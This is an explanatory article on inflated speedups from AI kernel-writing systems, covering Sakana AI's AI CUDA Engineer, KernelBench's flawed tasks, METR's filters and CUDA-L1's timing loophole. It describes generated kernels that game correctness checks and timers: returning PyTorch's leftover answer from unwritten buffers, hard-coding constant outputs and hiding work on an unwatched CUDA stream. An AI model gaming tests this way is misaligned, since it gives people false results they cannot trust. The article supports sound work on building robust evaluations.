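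The order test needs a fresh process or new inputs. If someone runs the kernel, then PyTorch, then the kernel again on the same matrices, the kernel's second run may return the answer PyTorch left in memory.

Testers can also keep the usual order and fill the output buffer with junk before the kernel starts. A correct kernel overwrites all of the junk, but one that leaves entries unwritten returns it and fails the comparison. The best filling is NaN ("not a number"), a floating-point value that doesn't equal anything, including itself. Zeros are a poor choice because nearly half the entries in a triangular product really are zero, and an untouched buffer of zeros would pass a task whose outputs all lie within 0.01 of zero. (METR had removed tasks like that from its version of the benchmark.) When a program switches on PyTorch's deterministic mode, torch.empty and torch.empty_like fill floating-point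 arrays with NaN by default, so the printed kernel would have returned 4,095 rows of NaN.

A third clue, which takes no extra work to check, is an exact match with PyTorch's output. Because of rounding, a new kernel that does its own computation should give a slightly different result from PyTorch's for a large matrix product. Here the difference was probably exactly zero, because the harness was comparing PyTorch's output with a copy of it. A kernel that calls cuBLAS could also match exactly, but it would run at about 1x PyTorch's speed. An exact match together with a 147x speedup is hard to explain if the kernel is doing the work.

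### Why the search kept the kernel

Someone testing a single hand-written kernel might never see this fault, because it occurs only when the kernel has a certain kind of mistake, the task leaves the answer in memory, and the allocator reuses the block that holds it. But Sakana AI's search generated 40 kernels for each task. If 1 in 100 of the kernels for the triangular task had this sort of launch error, the chance of at least one among 40 would be 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%.

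The search discarded kernels that failed the correctness check and ranked the rest by speed. Correct kernels for this task mostly ran slower than PyTorch. A kernel that passed the check without doing the work and had a measured speedup of 147x therefore ranked first, and no correct kernel could have displaced it.

The ranking also determined which kernels went into the models' next prompts. The prompt template includes an example kernel's running time and speedup over PyTorch, so a broken kernel would have appeared there as the best solution so far. A model that kept the broken kernel's launch code and changed something else would probably have produced another kernel with the same fault and about the same score. Crossover also starts from fast kernels, so it would have favored the broken one too.

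The printed code looks like an ordinary bug, although Sakana AI wrote in its public reply that the system had found a way to "cheat". The code contains loops and comments for a full calculation, but its launch line prevents almost all of that calculation from running. A model trying to exploit leftover memory would have had no reason to write the full calculation. Selection for speed is enough to explain how the bug became a headline result, even if the model never set out to deceive anyone. Telling the models to return correct results, as Sakana AI's prompts did, therefore offers little protection.

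### The fault was already known

METR had described the same effect on 14 February, six days before the announcement. While inspecting its models' kernels by hand, METR removed one result that was "way too fast". It believed that torch.empty had reused the memory holding the correct reference solution, so the kernel got the answer "for free". METR doesn't name the task or give the false speedup. It reports only one such case among its best solutions, although its agent made up to 300 attempts per task, far more than Sakana AI's search. That suggests the fault was rare in METR's harness, but the rate could easily differ in another.

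METR found the fault because the result looked too good. The same suspicion would have exposed the problem with the 147x claim. Lange and colleagues cite METR's post three times in the surviving version of their paper, once to criticize its use of average speedups, once for its selection of tasks and once in a list of coding benchmarks. The citations may date from the revision, so they don't prove that anyone at Sakana AI had read the warning before the launch.

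Lange and colleagues also write that they occasionally found models exploiting weak correctness tests during their experiments. They don't describe these exploits or say whether they found any before the launch.

Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, a wiki page, collects reactions from an argument that followed in Japan. It quotes the X user Kyo Takano, who defended Sakana AI. Takano reasoned that the company had used matching outputs as a proxy for equivalent calculations, and that an unexpected property of CUDA kernels had let the previous result get through the check. He thought such a flaw could be detected only after the fact and was certainly not intentional. Another X user, Shane Gu, complained on 21 February that the company had made a grand announcement without even intuitive tests.

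Takano is probably right about intent, and the diagnosis is good. But METR had already caught the flaw by looking at a result that was too fast, so the claim that nobody could have caught it in advance is hard to accept. Running the two versions in the opposite order takes a few minutes, and the company had only a handful of advertised record speedups to check.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later listed "no-op kernels with memory reuse" among common reward hacks in KernelBench (a no-op is code that does nothing). The lab doesn't say how often it has seen them or in whose systems. Still, together with the METR and Sakana AI cases, the listing shows that the weakness wasn't limited to one company's search. Any harness that runs the reference first and doesn't clear the output buffer may have it.

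### How many kernels were affected?

Outsiders publicly demonstrated the fault in one of Sakana AI's record kernels, the one for triangular matrices. The company acknowledged more cases but didn't say how many. In its statement on X, which Scrapbox reproduces, it said the exploit had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases". In the revised paper, Lange and colleagues write "in a small percentage of cases", but they don't say whether that is a percentage of all the kernels in the archive, of the correct ones, or of the best kernel for each task. One percent of the 17,481 kernels they list as correct would be about 175, while one percent of the 250 tasks would be two or three.

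The other advertised record, 381x for instance normalization, is suspect for a related reason. Lange and colleagues also print a kernel for that task, in which each block of threads first copies one whole channel of an image into shared memory, the small fast memory inside the chip. In KernelBench's original task, a channel has 256 × 256 numbers, which take up 262,144 bytes in FP32. An H100 allows a single block at most 232,448 bytes, and only 48 kilobytes without a special setting that the printed code doesn't use. The launch should therefore fail at this size. The code doesn't check whether it succeeded, so the function would return an output buffer that no kernel had written to.

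A launch that fails immediately would explain a 381x speedup much better than a fast normalization would, but this is an inference from the code, not a test result. PyTorch normally reports a failed launch the next time it starts one of its own kernels, so the harness should have rejected this one. It is also unclear where a correct answer would have come from, since instance normalization has no obvious intermediate array that equals its output. The printed kernel also can't have produced the 4.13x in the paper's main results unless those runs used smaller images or different launch code. Settling the matter would require running the kernel in the original harness.

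The record kernel for multiplication by a diagonal matrix, with a speedup of about 57x, does write every entry of its output. So do the printed kernels for cross-entropy loss and layer normalization. Their speedups therefore don't come from returning PyTorch's old answers left in memory, though they may still depend on a weak baseline or an unusual task.

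## What did Sakana AI correct, and what survived?

Sakana AI replied to its critics on X on 21 February 2025 (22 February in Japan), the day after the announcement. In the statement, which Scrapbox reproduces, the company thanked main_horse for testing its kernels and admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let a kernel return PyTorch's leftover answer. It also admitted that the system could find "other novel exploits in the benchmark's tasks". The company didn't describe these, but some KernelBench tasks have an answer that hardly varies with the input, and a kernel can pass them by writing a constant. Sakana AI said it had since strengthened its checks and timing "to eliminate many of such loopholes". It apologized to readers for "our oversight" and promised a revised paper soon.

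The statement gave no new speedup and no list of affected kernels. David Ha, the chief executive, gave Nikkei Asia a rough replacement figure. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated" to speed*, a short summary of the Nikkei report, quotes him as expecting results "closer to the 10% to 100% level". Code that runs 10% faster has a speedup of 1.1x, and 100% faster is 2x, so the claimed 10x to 100x had become roughly 1.1x to 2x. The summary doesn't make clear whether Ha meant single operations or the training of whole models. If he meant single operations, the range fits the median of 1.34x in the company's own paper.

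### The paper and the web pages

Lange and colleagues revised the February paper but kept its original date. Their paragraph on the fault closely follows the X statement, with a few edits that make the problem sound smaller. For example, "a number" of cases became "a small percentage". On X, the company said it had eliminated "many of such loopholes", while in the paper Lange and colleagues say they made the harness more robust "to eliminate such loopholes". The paragraph omits the apology and the admission about other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, they stress that people must check generated kernels before using them, but they don't list the results that changed.

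The abstract still reports speedups of at least 50x for multiplication by a diagonal matrix and for fused 3D convolutions. Seven months later, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the same six people included the diagonal task in a list of compromised KernelBench tasks, along with a 3D-convolution task that had one of the original paper's largest speedups.

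In November 2025, the project's web page still showed speedups of 381x and 147x and had no correction notice. It also listed 186 successful tasks, the same number as the revised paper. Triangular multiplication counts as a success at the page's 147x and as a failure at the paper's 0.77x, so the totals should differ by one unless another task made up the difference. Either Sakana AI updated the page's summary figures and left those two speedups in place, or the paper's summary figures predate the correction. The median of 1.34x hardly depends on this, because moving one task out of 250 from the top of the ranking to the bottom shifts the median by at most one place.

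The online archive was also still up in November 2025. One of its pages, for a multiplication of two transposed matrices, shows the code and the profiler's measurements but does not mention the fault. That kernel's output needed no correction, because its launch code starts 4,096 blocks of threads, which together write all 2,097,152 entries of the result. But a folder name in the page's log contains the date 2 February 2025, so the kernel comes from a run before the announcement, and the page does not show whether anyone retested it with the repaired harness.

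Sakana AI doesn't seem to have published a list of the affected kernels with their old and new speedups. Anyone who wants to train a model on the archive therefore has to re-test all of the roughly 17,000 kernels labelled correct, even if only a few are wrong.

By August 2026, Sakana AI had replaced the February announcement. The address that once carried the claim of 10 to 100 times speedups now leads to *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, a page with the follow-up paper's abstract and a link to the preprint. The page mentions neither the February claim nor the apology. In November 2026, the company's blog index listed later work on evolving code with language models, such as *ShinkaEvolve in Action*, but not the February announcement. The index's Japanese entries include more of the history. One is titled, in translation, "Sakana's paper mistake: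 the CEO on overhaste and the problem of AI cheating", and another presents the September work as a follow-up to the AI CUDA Engineer.

### How robust-kbench tests a kernel

The follow-up paper introduces robust-kbench, a new set of tasks with a stricter harness. The tasks come from a small network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, ResNet-18, and Transformers such as Meta's Llama language models. Lange and colleagues report speedups for twelve kernels. Four of these compute backward passes, which the February system didn't attempt.

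A kernel must give correct answers across several input sizes, weight initialization methods, and random seeds. In the printed example, a linear layer's backward pass, the batch size is 4 or 64, the number of inputs is 128 or 4,096, and the number of outputs is 10 or 4,096. The tolerance is 0.00001, a thousand times tighter than KernelBench's. That should reject a matrix kernel that switches from FP32 to TF32, since the rounding error in PyTorch's TF32 example was about 0.002.

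The harness warms up each kernel with 25 runs and then times 2,000 more, compared with 3 and 100 in KernelBench. Lange and colleagues also timed their finished kernels with several methods. The same kernels were generally faster whichever method they used, but the size of the speedup varied.

These changes deal better with hard-coded answers than with the fault that embarrassed the company, because a kernel given new inputs can still return leftover memory. Running the kernel first or filling its output buffer with junk would prevent this, but Lange and colleagues don't mention either in their description of the harness. Their examples of cheating, which include skipping redundant operations, hard-coding input patterns, and relying on particular weights, also leave out leftover memory. The released code may well contain a fix, since the company had said in February that it repaired the harness,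 but the paper doesn't explain it.

Sakana AI also added a filter made of language models to the search. In each of ten rounds, models propose eight kernels. A language model then uses three verifier prompts to vote on whether each kernel will compile, handle memory properly and produce correct numbers. The four kernels with the most votes go on to real tests on a GPU. Another model wrote the verifier prompts and revised them over 20 rounds, using summaries of the verifiers' mistakes.

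On balanced sets of 30 kernels, where guessing would score 50%, the compilation verifier was right 82% of the time, the memory verifier 80% and the numerical verifier 73%. With so few kernels, a measured accuracy of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 63% to 90%. Lange and colleagues had also tuned the verifiers' prompts on these same sets, though they report that the prompts also worked on about 20 kernels the tuning hadn't used.

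That is accurate enough to save GPU time. With the verifiers, the share of forward-pass kernels that worked rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. But it is too weak to protect against false records. The votes only rank the eight proposals, so a kernel that fails one vote still reaches the GPU if fewer than four others do better. The memory verifier was also meant for other problems; its tuning instructions give the example of a kernel allocating more memory than is available. Catching an unwritten output would fall to the numerical verifier, the least accurate of the three.

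### Results on the new tasks

Lange and colleagues summarize the forward-pass results as speedups of up to 2.5x over PyTorch eager, with smaller gains on backward passes. A more detailed table in their appendix gives these speedups on an H100:

| Kernel | Over eager | Over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization, forward | 12.52x | 0.18x |
| Llama RMS normalization, forward | 3.93x | 2.39x |
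| MNIST convolution, ReLU and pooling, forward | 3.40x | 5.49x |
| MNIST linear layer and ReLU, forward | 2.65x | 5.58x |
| ResNet block, forward | 2.49x | 2.59x |
| MNIST linear layer, forward | 2.21x | 6.16x |
| Llama feedforward block, forward | 1.00x | 1.02x |
| MNIST cross-entropy loss, forward | 0.91x | 24.87x |
| MNIST linear layer and ReLU, backward | 1.20x | 1.87x |
| MNIST linear layer, backward | 1.19x | 1.84x |
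| MNIST max pooling, backward | 1.14x | 1.09x |
| MNIST cross-entropy loss, backward | 0.97x | 1.98x |

Four of the eight forward kernels have speedups above the 2.5x in the summary. Lange and colleagues don't explain this, beyond a general warning that speedups depend on the evaluation environment. The layer-normalization result is the hardest to interpret. If both of its figures are right, torch.compile runs that operation about 70 times faster than eager PyTorch. The 12.52x speedup would then reflect a very slow baseline, and the new kernel would be more than five times slower than torch.compile, which takes one extra line of code to use. But according to a note in the same appendix, the layer-normalization speedup is measured over torch.compile, which contradicts the table.

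The cross-entropy kernel, by contrast, is 25 times as fast as torch.compile's version but slower than eager, so torch.compile made this small operation about 27 times slower. Several MNIST tasks are probably too small to show much about a kernel's quality. The printed configuration for timing the linear layer's backward pass has a batch of 64 examples, 128 inputs and 10 outputs. The two matrix products in that pass need about 164,000 multiplications, which would take roughly five nanoseconds at the H100's peak FP32 rate, while launching a kernel takes microseconds. Faster arithmetic therefore explains little of the 1.19x speedup, which probably comes from launching fewer kernels or from lower overhead around them.

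The two Llama tasks are more informative about language models. The feedforward block consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, and the search found no speedup there. RMS normalization, which rescales a list of numbers by their typical size, does little arithmetic and benefits from fusion. Its new kernel achieved speedups of 3.93x over eager PyTorch and 2.39x over torch.compile. February's results had the same pattern.

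Even the real gains depend on the input size and the GPU. Although a kernel had to be correct at several input sizes, the search optimized its speed at only one. When Lange and colleagues timed the kernels on sizes the search hadn't used, those for layer normalization and for the linear layer with ReLU lost performance, while the ResNet kernel kept its advantage. But the ResNet kernel's speedup over eager fell from 2.49x on the H100 to 1.34x on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and the max-pooling backward kernel became slower than eager on both of the other GPUs they tried.

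The search seems to help. Lange and colleagues compared it with taking the best of 40 kernels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. On the MNIST linear layer with ReLU, the search reached 2.65x and Claude 0.39x, and Claude's backward kernels reached at most 0.23x. But on the forward cross-entropy task, Claude alone reached 1.83x and the search 0.91x. The cost per kernel had fallen from $15 in February to about $5.

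None of this corrects the February results, because the tasks, the harness and most of the models are different. The only link is a run of the new system on 200 KernelBench tasks, where the average speedup fell from 3.13x to 1.49x after Lange and colleagues excluded the flawed tasks.

### Who was at fault?

Sakana AI wrote in its statement that the system had found a way to "cheat", and the company apologized for its own oversight. People have since argued over these two explanations.

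The first explanation accounts for how a false result reached the top of the ranking and why it is hard to fix a test by closing holes one at a time. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that after it patches known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect. Clark followed this explanation when he wrote that the system "essentially marked its own homework". That description is slightly inaccurate, because Sakana AI's harness evaluated the kernels, and the company was responsible for the harness. Clark also attributed the company's sentence about the memory exploit to the Twitter user who had tested the kernels.

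The search produced a ranked list, and people picked the 147x result from it for a web page, so the system's cheating can't explain why Sakana AI published it. Lucas Beyer made this point. Shane Gu went further, writing that a company that couldn't do basic evaluation could hardly be expected to develop products, which he thought took a hundred times as much care as research.

Some evidence suggests that Sakana AI had seen this kind of fault before. In *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, before the article included the company's statement, Halfacree reported that Sakana AI had discarded early results because the system reused output from a previous PyTorch run. If the company knew this before the launch, and didn't learn it from main_horse, it should have suspected a similar fault when it saw the 147x speedup.

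The September paper puts more of the blame on benchmarks, citing their "exploitable loopholes". That is fair for tasks with a constant answer, which came from KernelBench. But Sakana AI itself had traced the memory fault to the evaluation code it was using, and it could still have read the code behind a record result despite flaws in the benchmark. Failing to check the launch figures was the more serious failure, because a check would have been quick, whereas bugs in test code are common and hard to rule out.

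Neither explanation requires anyone to have meant to deceive. The triangular kernel probably contained an ordinary coding error. The team hoped for large speedups and the kernels had passed an automatic correctness check, which is enough to explain why nobody looked harder. Kyo Takano had a point when he objected to people calling the paper a joke or a malicious lie. Evidence that a model intended to deceive would be something like a reasoning trace in which it plans to return old memory, or code that searches for PyTorch's buffer. Neither Sakana AI nor its critics seem to have published anything like that.

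## How much of the reported speedup came from flawed benchmark tasks?

All three speedups above 50x in Sakana AI's February charts came from KernelBench tasks where nearly all of the PyTorch baseline's work was unnecessary and a kernel could skip it. The memory fault did not contribute to these speedups, because the kernels write a correct number to every entry of their output.

### Three shortcuts

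The diagonal task starts from a list a of 4,096 numbers and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix B. The PyTorch code turns a into a diagonal matrix and multiplies the two, so each entry of the result is

$$(\operatorname{diag}(a)\,B)_{ij} = \sum_k \operatorname{diag}(a)_{ik}\,B_{kj} = a_i B_{ij}$$

PyTorch adds up 4,096 products for each entry of the result, although all but one are zero. Scaling each row of B takes 16.8 million multiplications instead of 68.7 billion, 4,096 times fewer.

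The speedup is much smaller than 4,096x because the kernel still has to read B and write the result. That moves about 134 million bytes, which takes at least 0.04 milliseconds at the H100's memory speed of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Lange and colleagues report a runtime of about 0.05 milliseconds, which is close to that minimum, and a 54x speedup over eager PyTorch. torch.compile doesn't remove the wasteful multiplication either, and the speedup over it is 55x.

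Very little of the speedup came from the search for faster kernels. According to Lange and colleagues' February paper, the first CUDA translation already had a 40x speedup, and optimization then made it about 1.4 times faster. The kernel would probably at best match a one-line PyTorch version, because both would move the same amount of data.

The softmax task hides its waste better. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1:

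$$\operatorname{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

One KernelBench task has the same correct output whatever the input. It runs a 3D convolution, averages the result over all channels, adds a bias, and then applies softmax across the channels. Softmax rescales a list of numbers so that they sum to 1. The averaging leaves only one channel, so softmax replaces every value with 1. The task then applies tanh and multiplies by a constant, so every entry of the correct answer is tanh(1), about 0.76, times that constant.

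In September 2025, Lange and colleagues published a kernel for this task with a speedup of 124x. The model that wrote it included a comment explaining that softmax of a single value is "always 1.0". The kernel still contains the loops for the convolution and the average, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them, which is presumably why the kernel is so fast.

The largest speedup in the February charts, 129x, belongs to a task that combines a 3D convolution, a group normalization and a mean. Group normalization splits the convolution's 16 channels into eight groups of two, then shifts and rescales each group so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. It then multiplies each channel by a weight and adds a bias. In this task all the weights are 1, so each group still has a mean of 0 before the biases come in. When the last step averages everything, only the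 biases are left:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{c=1}^{16}\beta_c$$

The task sets every bias to 0.02, so the correct answer is 0.02 for every input. PyTorch does about 2.1 billion multiplications in the convolution to compute it. One kernel in Lange and colleagues' archive uses a single thread to average the 16 biases and write the result 128 times, once for each example in the batch. It never reads the input. Reading the input alone would take about 7.5 microseconds at the H100's full memory speed, roughly as long as the whole kernel takes.

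The archive page ranks twenty kernels for this task, two at 128.51x and eighteen at 112.45x. The kernels are named for vectorized operations, unrolled loops and other optimizations, but the two speedups fit a PyTorch time of 0.90 milliseconds divided by kernel times of 7 and 8 microseconds, a measured difference of one microsecond between first place and third.

DeepSeek R1 wrote kernels with these shortcuts even when it wasn't asked for speed. In the translation stage, Sakana AI's prompts asked only for working CUDA code, and the model still produced a 112x kernel for the group normalization task and a 59x kernel for the softmax task. This makes it hard to describe the kernels as attempts to trick the timer, especially since there is little reason to do the full computation when the answer is constant.

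The three shortcuts aren't equally safe to use. Scaling the rows is correct for any diagonal matrix, and softmax of one ordinary number is always 1. But the group normalization kernel is correct only while the weights within each group are equal. Training changes the weights, and the mean then depends on the input. In a trained network, this kernel would give wrong answers without an error message.

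### METR's filters

METR had already noticed in early 2025 that many KernelBench tasks had answers that barely depended on the input. It removed tasks for any of three reasons:

- All the outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors can be as large as the answer.
- The outputs hardly change when the random inputs change, so a kernel can store the answer and return it.
- The outputs are nearly uniform along one of the array's axes, which makes the task unrealistically easy.

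METR reports that filtering out flawed tasks removed 45 of the 250 main tasks. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later gave the number as 43. Neither explains the difference, which is too small to matter.

Some of the removed tasks simplify to a constant. One of METR's examples is the mean of a softmax. Softmax outputs add up to 1, so the mean of n outputs is 1/n for any input. Other tasks are nearly constant because they average many random numbers. For instance, the mean squared difference between two lists of a million standard normal numbers is 2, give or take about 0.003. KernelBench's tolerance at that value is 0.03, so a kernel that ignores both lists and returns 2 will practically always pass.

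METR repaired some tasks instead of dropping them. For tasks that compute an average, it randomized the spread of the inputs so that the right answer changes from one test to the next. For recurrent networks that kept an internal state between calls, it made that state an explicit input.

METR's filters check only the output. They should catch the softmax and group normalization tasks, but not the diagonal task, whose outputs vary as much as those of an ordinary matrix calculation. METR warned that some of the remaining tasks probably had flaws it had missed.

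### From 3.13x to 1.49x

In September, Lange and colleagues ran a rebuilt version of their system on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2. It clearly beat Kevin-32B, a model that Cognition AI had trained to write CUDA kernels. But Lange and colleagues then found that the speedups came largely from loopholes in the benchmark. Excluding the compromised tasks cut the system's average speedup from 3.13x to 1.49x.

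They identified these tasks with filters based on METR's, plus one that measured how much the output changes with the input alone. They also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for PyTorch code that was inherently inefficient or did work that had no effect on the result. The three worked examples fared as follows:

| Check | Diagonal matrix | Softmax of one value | Group normalization and mean |
|---|---|---|---|
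| Output close to zero | passed | passed | passed |
| Little variation across seeds | passed | failed | failed |
| Uniform along an axis | passed | failed | failed |
| Input has little effect | passed | failed | failed |
| Claude finds the baseline inefficient | failed | failed | passed |

Of the 200 tasks, 88 failed at least one check, and 62 of those failed only Claude's check. Some of Claude's verdicts are hard to defend. It passed the group normalization task, where the entire convolution is unnecessary, but flagged a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a ReLU, one of the most common sequences in neural networks. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026), an Intel paper about another kernel-writing system, also reports that Claude's answers were sometimes wrong, and it calls the uniformity check too strict. Using only the other three numerical checks, it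 would keep 223 of KernelBench's 250 main tasks. The share of flawed tasks therefore ranges from 11% to 44%, depending on the definition.

The choice of definition probably affects the average less than one might expect from these percentages. If 3.13x is an arithmetic mean over 200 tasks, the speedups add up to 626. The printed kernels for the softmax and diagonal tasks account for 175 of that, and the mean of the other 198 tasks is about 2.3x. If the new system also found the group normalization shortcut and it was again worth around 120x, dropping that task too would lower the mean to about 1.7x. Three tasks would then account for most of the fall from 3.13x to 1.49x, and the other 85 exclusions would account for the rest.

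The audit tested the rebuilt system with newer models (o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1), so it doesn't give corrected figures for the February results. Nobody seems to have published the same before-and-after comparison for the original system. Its three speedups above 50x would have added about 1.07 to an arithmetic mean over all 250 tasks, but Sakana AI reported medians, which three outliers barely change. The flawed tasks therefore explain the speedups of 50x and more in the paper's abstract much better than they explain the median of 1.34x. The median may still be a little too high if many of the tasks Claude objected to did have wasteful baselines.

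### Tasks that lasted microseconds

A task that is too small can also give a misleading speedup. Launching a kernel takes a few microseconds, which is negligible if the kernel runs for several milliseconds but can be most of the measured time if it runs for 5 microseconds.

Suppose that each launch costs 5 microseconds and that a small task needs 6 microseconds of actual work. The table shows the effect of two different improvements on this task and on one 500 times larger. (It ignores the memory traffic that fusion would also save, and any overlap between launches.)

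| Improvement | Small task | Task 500 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| One kernel replaces three but does the same work | 21 to 11 microseconds: 1.9x | 3,015 to 3,005 microseconds: 1.0x |
| One kernel does its work twice as fast | 11 to 8 microseconds: 1.4x | 3,005 to 1,505 microseconds: 2.0x |

Merging three launches looks like the better optimization on the small task, even though the GPU does the same work as before. It gives no speedup on the large task, where the measured time reflects the full benefit of better kernel code.

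Tri Dao, the lead author of FlashAttention, pointed out that KernelBench had this problem. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks that took only microseconds on an H100. In KernelBench v0.1 it enlarged their inputs, and shrank the inputs of tasks that took more than 15 milliseconds, aiming for a range of 1 to 15 milliseconds:

| Task | Original time | Time in v0.1 |
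|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.013 ms | 6.97 ms |
| Sum reduction | 0.0148 ms | 5.41 ms |
| Batched matrix multiplication | 0.104 ms | 8.47 ms |
| Square matrix multiplication | 0.347 ms | 3.81 ms |

Longer tasks also make fake results easier to spot. The group normalization kernel did almost nothing and still took 7 microseconds. A kernel that took that long would show a plausible speedup of about 1.9x on the original ReLU task, but about 1,000x on the new one.

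Wiedemann and colleagues dealt with small tasks by changing the timer instead. Their harness runs a fast kernel many times before waiting for the GPU to finish, which spreads the overhead of waiting over all the runs, and keeps measuring for at least a second. This gives steadier timings, but a tiny task remains a poor test of how a kernel handles large amounts of data.

### The other repairs in v0.1

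The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab also reviewed the tasks that METR had removed, replacing only those it couldn't fix. In Level 1, it replaced two tasks, a loss function based on cosine similarity and a product of many random numbers. The product of a few hundred standard normal numbers is usually too small for FP32 to represent, so the correct output was zero and an array of zeros would pass. Elsewhere in Level 1, the lab corrected loss functions with superfluous dimensions and removed scaling factors that pushed outputs close to zero.

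Many Level 2 tasks had chains of operations that cancelled each other out. The lab gives the example of a softmax after a global mean, which produces only ones. This is the shortcut behind the 124x kernel. In other tasks, a convolution enlarged an image and a pooling step immediately shrank it, or a second normalization had no effect because an earlier step had already normalized the numbers. The lab had included these operations to make the tasks more complex. It later changed their order, restored missing layers and corrected the shapes of biases. In Level 3, it made the state of recurrent networks an explicit input, as METR had done, and gave the biases more varied starting values.

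Version 0.1 still uses standard normal inputs by default, but it also has an optional function that draws test inputs from several distributions, including some with many extreme values. This helps catch kernels that are correct only for typical inputs. It doesn't fix tasks whose answer is constant, because a kernel that returns the constant is correct for every distribution.

The lab kept some of the redundant operations that METR had objected to, either because they reflect ordinary practice, as in image classification, or because they test an unusual case that a kernel should handle.

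### Is removing redundant work a real optimization?

Researchers disagree most about the diagonal task. In September, Lange and colleagues presented their kernel for it as an example of an exploit, arguing that the PyTorch code should have scaled the rows directly. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the same shortcut as a success and features it prominently in its introduction. Its system, a language model trained to write faster CUDA code, used the shortcut to get a 64x speedup on an A100. *CUDA Agent* (2026), about another trained system, also describes the shortcut as a use of the matrix's algebraic structure.

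There is a good case for counting this speedup, because the kernel gives the right answer for every input, and someone whose program contained that PyTorch code would see the operation run more than 50 times faster. Removing unnecessary work is a normal part of optimizing a program, and here torch.compile fails to do it. Real research code contains plenty of waste that its authors never noticed. Wiedemann and colleagues argue that tasks with inefficient baselines don't need to be removed, because the comparison is still fair.

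It is fair as a comparison between two programs. The trouble starts when a company uses the result as evidence that its system writes excellent kernels, because the size of the speedup depends mostly on choices that the benchmark's authors made. If PyTorch multiplies at the chip's peak rate and the new kernel reads and writes at full memory speed, the speedup for N-by-N matrices is

$$\frac{2N^3/F}{8N^2/M} = \frac{N M}{4F}$$

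where F is the number of arithmetic operations per second and M is the number of bytes the memory can move per second. For an H100 in FP32 and N = 4,096, this comes to about 51x. With matrices twice as wide, the same code would get about 102x. With matrices a quarter as wide, it would get about 13x, or less once launch overhead starts to matter.

The diagonal kernel does everything the task requires and comes close to the hardware limit, so "exploit" is too harsh a word for it. The word fits the group normalization kernel much better, because that kernel's output stops being correct once the network is trained. The softmax kernel is correct but useless in practice, because the network it speeds up produces the same constant for every input. A programmer would want to know about that flaw, and would gain nothing from getting the constant 124 times faster.

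## Why did CUDA-L1's average speedup fall from 17.7x to 3.12x?

The average fell mainly because about a third of CUDA-L1's kernels did their work on a CUDA stream that the timer wasn't watching. Li and colleagues, who publish as the DeepReinforce team, announced the system in July 2025 as a language model trained to write faster GPU code. They claimed a mean speedup of 17.7x over all 250 KernelBench tasks on an A100 and called the improvement "unprecedented". By the fifth version of the paper, in August, the figures looked very different:

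| | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speedup | 17.7x | 3.12x |
| Median speedup | 1.81x | 1.42x |
| Largest speedup | 449x | 120x |
| Mean on Level 3 (whole networks) | 50.8x | 2.96x |

The mean fell 82% and the median only 22%, so most of the July figure came from a minority of very large speedups. Many of these were in Level 3. The speedups on its 50 networks added up to 2,540 in July, more than half of the total for all 250 tasks, and to 148 after the correction. The July mean of 50.8x on whole networks should have looked odd, because five months earlier Sakana AI's system had not reached 10x over eager on any of them.

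### A model trained on its own speedups

Li and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, and trained it in three stages. First they collected 2,105 working kernels from six existing models and trained DeepSeek-V3 to imitate them. Then they had the model write its own kernels and trained it on the ones that ran and gave correct answers. Only the third stage, which they call contrastive reinforcement learning, rewarded speed.

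Ordinary reinforcement learning never shows the model its scores. In the contrastive version, the prompt contains several earlier kernels with their measured speedups, and the model has to explain why some are faster before it writes a new one. Training then uses the new kernel's speedup to update the model and includes it with the kernel's code in later prompts, so a false speedup distorts both the update and those prompts.

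Li and colleagues tested the model on the same 250 tasks they had used to train it. The headline figures therefore show how well it could optimize code it was trained on, and give little evidence about its performance on new code. Li and colleagues nevertheless claim in the abstract that the skill carries over.

### How a second stream hides the work

KernelBench times new code by placing one marker in the main stream before the call and another after it, so it measures only the work between the two markers in that stream. The harness waits for the whole GPU to finish only after placing the end marker.

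Suppose that a calculation takes 5 milliseconds in both PyTorch's version and the new one, but the new code puts it in a second stream:

| Time | Main stream | Second stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | start marker | empty |
| 0.01 ms | nothing to do | calculation starts |
| 0.02 ms | end marker | calculation still running |
| 5.01 ms | nothing to do | calculation finishes |

The timer reads 0.02 milliseconds, a speedup of 250x, although the calculation is no faster than before. The measured time doesn't include the wait at the end, but that wait gives the second stream time to finish. If the harness also waits before checking the output, the output passes the check.

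Streams can legitimately speed up a program by running two small, independent operations at the same time, which uses more of the GPU than either would alone. Programmers normally make the main stream wait for the other stream before anything uses its result. The kernels that exploited streams skipped this wait, so their measured times were false, and in a real program the next operation might read an unfinished output.

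In the July paper, Li and colleagues mistook the effect for an optimization. Their breakdown of speedups by technique credited extra streams with 124x on a 3D convolution task and 262x on a GRU. A second stream adds no arithmetic circuits or memory bandwidth. A GRU also processes a sequence one step at a time, and each step needs the result of the previous one, so little can run in parallel. A 262x gain from streams alone strongly suggested that the timer was missing some of the work.

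The corrected paper reports that 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8%) used the loophole in the team's "initial implementation" and produced an overall speedup of 18x. Li and colleagues describe this as a problem they ran into during training. They don't say in that passage that 18x is almost exactly the mean they published in July, but the match leaves little doubt that it is the same result. If the other 168 kernels averaged about 3.12x, the 82 must have averaged around 48x to give a mean of 17.7x.

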